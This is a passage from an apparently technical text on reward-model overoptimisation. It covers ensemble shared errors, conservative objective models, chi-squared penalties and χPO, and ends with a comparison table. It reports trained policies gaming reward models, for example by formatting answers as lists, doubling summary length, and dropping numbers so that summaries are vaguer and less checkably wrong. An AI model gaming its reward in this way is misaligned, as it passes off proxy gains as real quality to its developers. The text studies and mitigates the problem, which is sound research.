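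Even the more diverse ensembles had shared errors. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the assistant's answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training also doubled the length of summaries on one task, and on another it removed numbers from summaries because vaguer ones were less likely to contain a factual error. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the errors.

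A short calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose each of five models has an error with standard deviation 1, and any two errors have correlation 0.9. The average score then has an error with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{0.9 + \frac{0.1}{5}} = 0.96$$

but the expected variance among the five scores is only $0.1 \times \frac45 = 0.08$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28. The ensemble's error is more than three times as large as its disagreement suggests. More members would barely help, since the first figure can't fall below $\sqrt{0.9} = 0.95$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the optimised policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

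Later experiments have also given mixed results. Wolf and colleagues found that combining reward models from different rounds helped little when the models were small, but nearly matched training on all the data when they had 160 million parameters. Wang and colleagues used the minimum of two reward models from different families, which should have made shared errors less likely. This lowered the win rate from 66.6% to 61.4%, and the answers grew to 728 tokens. Neither reward model could check facts, so they shared that weakness despite their different pretraining. The experiment used only two reward models and two training runs, too few to rule out a benefit from larger ensembles.

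### Conservative objective models

A conservative objective model needs no ensemble. The engineer trains a single surrogate to give worse predictions at the points an optimiser reaches. For minimisation, the training loss is

$$\text{average squared error} + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reached}}[\hat f(x)]\right)$$

During training, a short search on the current surrogate starts from points in the data and moves downhill. The second term then raises the surrogate's value where the search ended and lowers it on the data. The method mentioned earlier, which creates adversarial samples with 50 gradient steps, works this way.

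In the straight-line example, the search reaches $x = 8$, so training raises the prediction there. A surrogate flexible enough to bend at $x = 2$ can raise it without fitting the data any worse. Once the prediction no longer falls beyond $x = 2$, the search stops there, at the edge of the data. This design is far better than the one at $x = 8$ but is still not the true minimum.

The method can fail if the surrogate is too rigid or $\alpha$ is too large. If the surrogate must remain a straight line, raising its value at $x = 8$ tilts the whole line. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and data spread evenly between 0 and 2, one update changes the slope from −0.98 to 0.07. The next search moves towards $x = 0$, the worst point in the data.

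Conservative training also can't distinguish a false improvement from a real one that lies outside the data. It might have missed the DNA sequences mentioned earlier, which the oracle scored well above anything in the training data. A good value of $\alpha$ depends on how far from the data the original surrogate stays accurate, which the engineer usually can't tell without new measurements.

### Measuring distance with chi-squared

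A KL budget allows a policy to make a few very rare answers much more common. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, one-in-a-trillion answers became a billion times more common at a KL divergence of only 0.02. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to such changes:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

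KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a billionfold increase in the ratio adds only 20.7 to the logarithm. For the policy in the example, the chi-squared divergence is about one million.

Chi-squared also has a direct connection to prediction error. Let $u(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer $y$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, optimisation can increase the average overrating by at most

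$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(u)}$$

A small average error therefore limits how much an optimiser can exploit the errors when the chi-squared divergence is also limited. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated the 1% of answers that were bad by 2, which gives an error variance of 0.0396. If chi-squared is at most 1, the average overrating can rise by at most 0.2, so bad answers can make up at most 11% of the total, compared with 95% under best-of-300.

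Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as common, so its chi-squared divergence is at most $n-1$. The possible increase in overrating therefore grows with $\sqrt n$, even though the KL divergence grows only with $\log n$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that regret can grow this fast by constructing problems in which it is at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt n$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 1000$, this lower bound is 0.53.

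Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's answers, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy can then be written as $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. Optimisation can raise the average of the leftover part by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

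$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If $\rho = 0.8$, chi-squared is 0.25 and the proxy has risen by 0.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25. If the proxy has risen by only 0.3, the guaranteed gain is zero. A developer can check this during training without new labels, but needs a sample of answers with true rewards to estimate $\rho$. The guarantee compares the policy only with its starting point, so the true reward could already have passed its peak.

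For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as which actions they choose. In their simulation of an insulin controller, for example, slightly smaller doses at each step look like a minor change, but over time they can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the starting policy's −72.6. A KL penalty on the situations and actions reached gave −48.9, and a chi-squared penalty on them gave −47.6. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing situations as well as actions, and little from using chi-squared.

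In their language-model experiment, where the two comparisons are equivalent, the gold reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 at the start and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with KL. Both penalised results use the best penalty strength, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

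Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared to direct preference optimisation. Their method, χPO, replaces the reward that DPO attributes to the policy, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

This corresponds to a penalty on the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. In the earlier example with a bonus of 0.5 for apologies, the combined penalty would limit them to 4.4% of answers, compared with 60% under the KL penalty alone. It would also limit a rare but excellent kind of answer with the same bonus to 4.4%, so the developer may need a smaller $\beta$ to make real progress.

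Under χPO's guarantee, the number of comparisons it needs to compete with a given policy grows with that policy's coverage coefficient, which is its chi-squared divergence plus 1. The coefficient is 100 for a policy that always gives an answer the starting policy gives 1% of the time, and a million if the starting policy gives that answer once in a million attempts. Without pessimism, the data would have to cover every policy the method might choose. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove their result for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and show that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind for preferences in general.

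### What each method addresses and costs

Only checking candidates and refitting the surrogate deal directly with artificial minima, because they add true values where the search stopped. Averaging an ensemble can smooth out ripples that differ between its members, but pessimism and distance limits mainly address candidates that the surrogate overrates. The resource requirements below exclude the data used to train the first surrogate.

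| Method | Mechanism it addresses | Further true evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Artificial minima and extrapolation error | One per step tried, plus any needed to refit the surrogate |
| Assistance | Artificial minima and extrapolation error | One per step tried, plus $n+1$ for each slope estimate |
| New labels in rounds | Extrapolation error and the optimiser's curse | Comparisons for 1,000 prompts per round in Wolf and colleagues' experiment |
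| Audits | Overrated answers of any kind that the gold reward can detect | 6,100 to 61,400 per training run in Wang and colleagues' experiment |
| Ensembles | The optimiser's curse, where errors differ between members | None |
| Conservative objective models | Extrapolation error | None during the search, but some to choose $\alpha$ well |
| Chi-squared limits | Large errors on rare answers | A sample to estimate $\rho$ for Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, and some to choose the penalty's strength |
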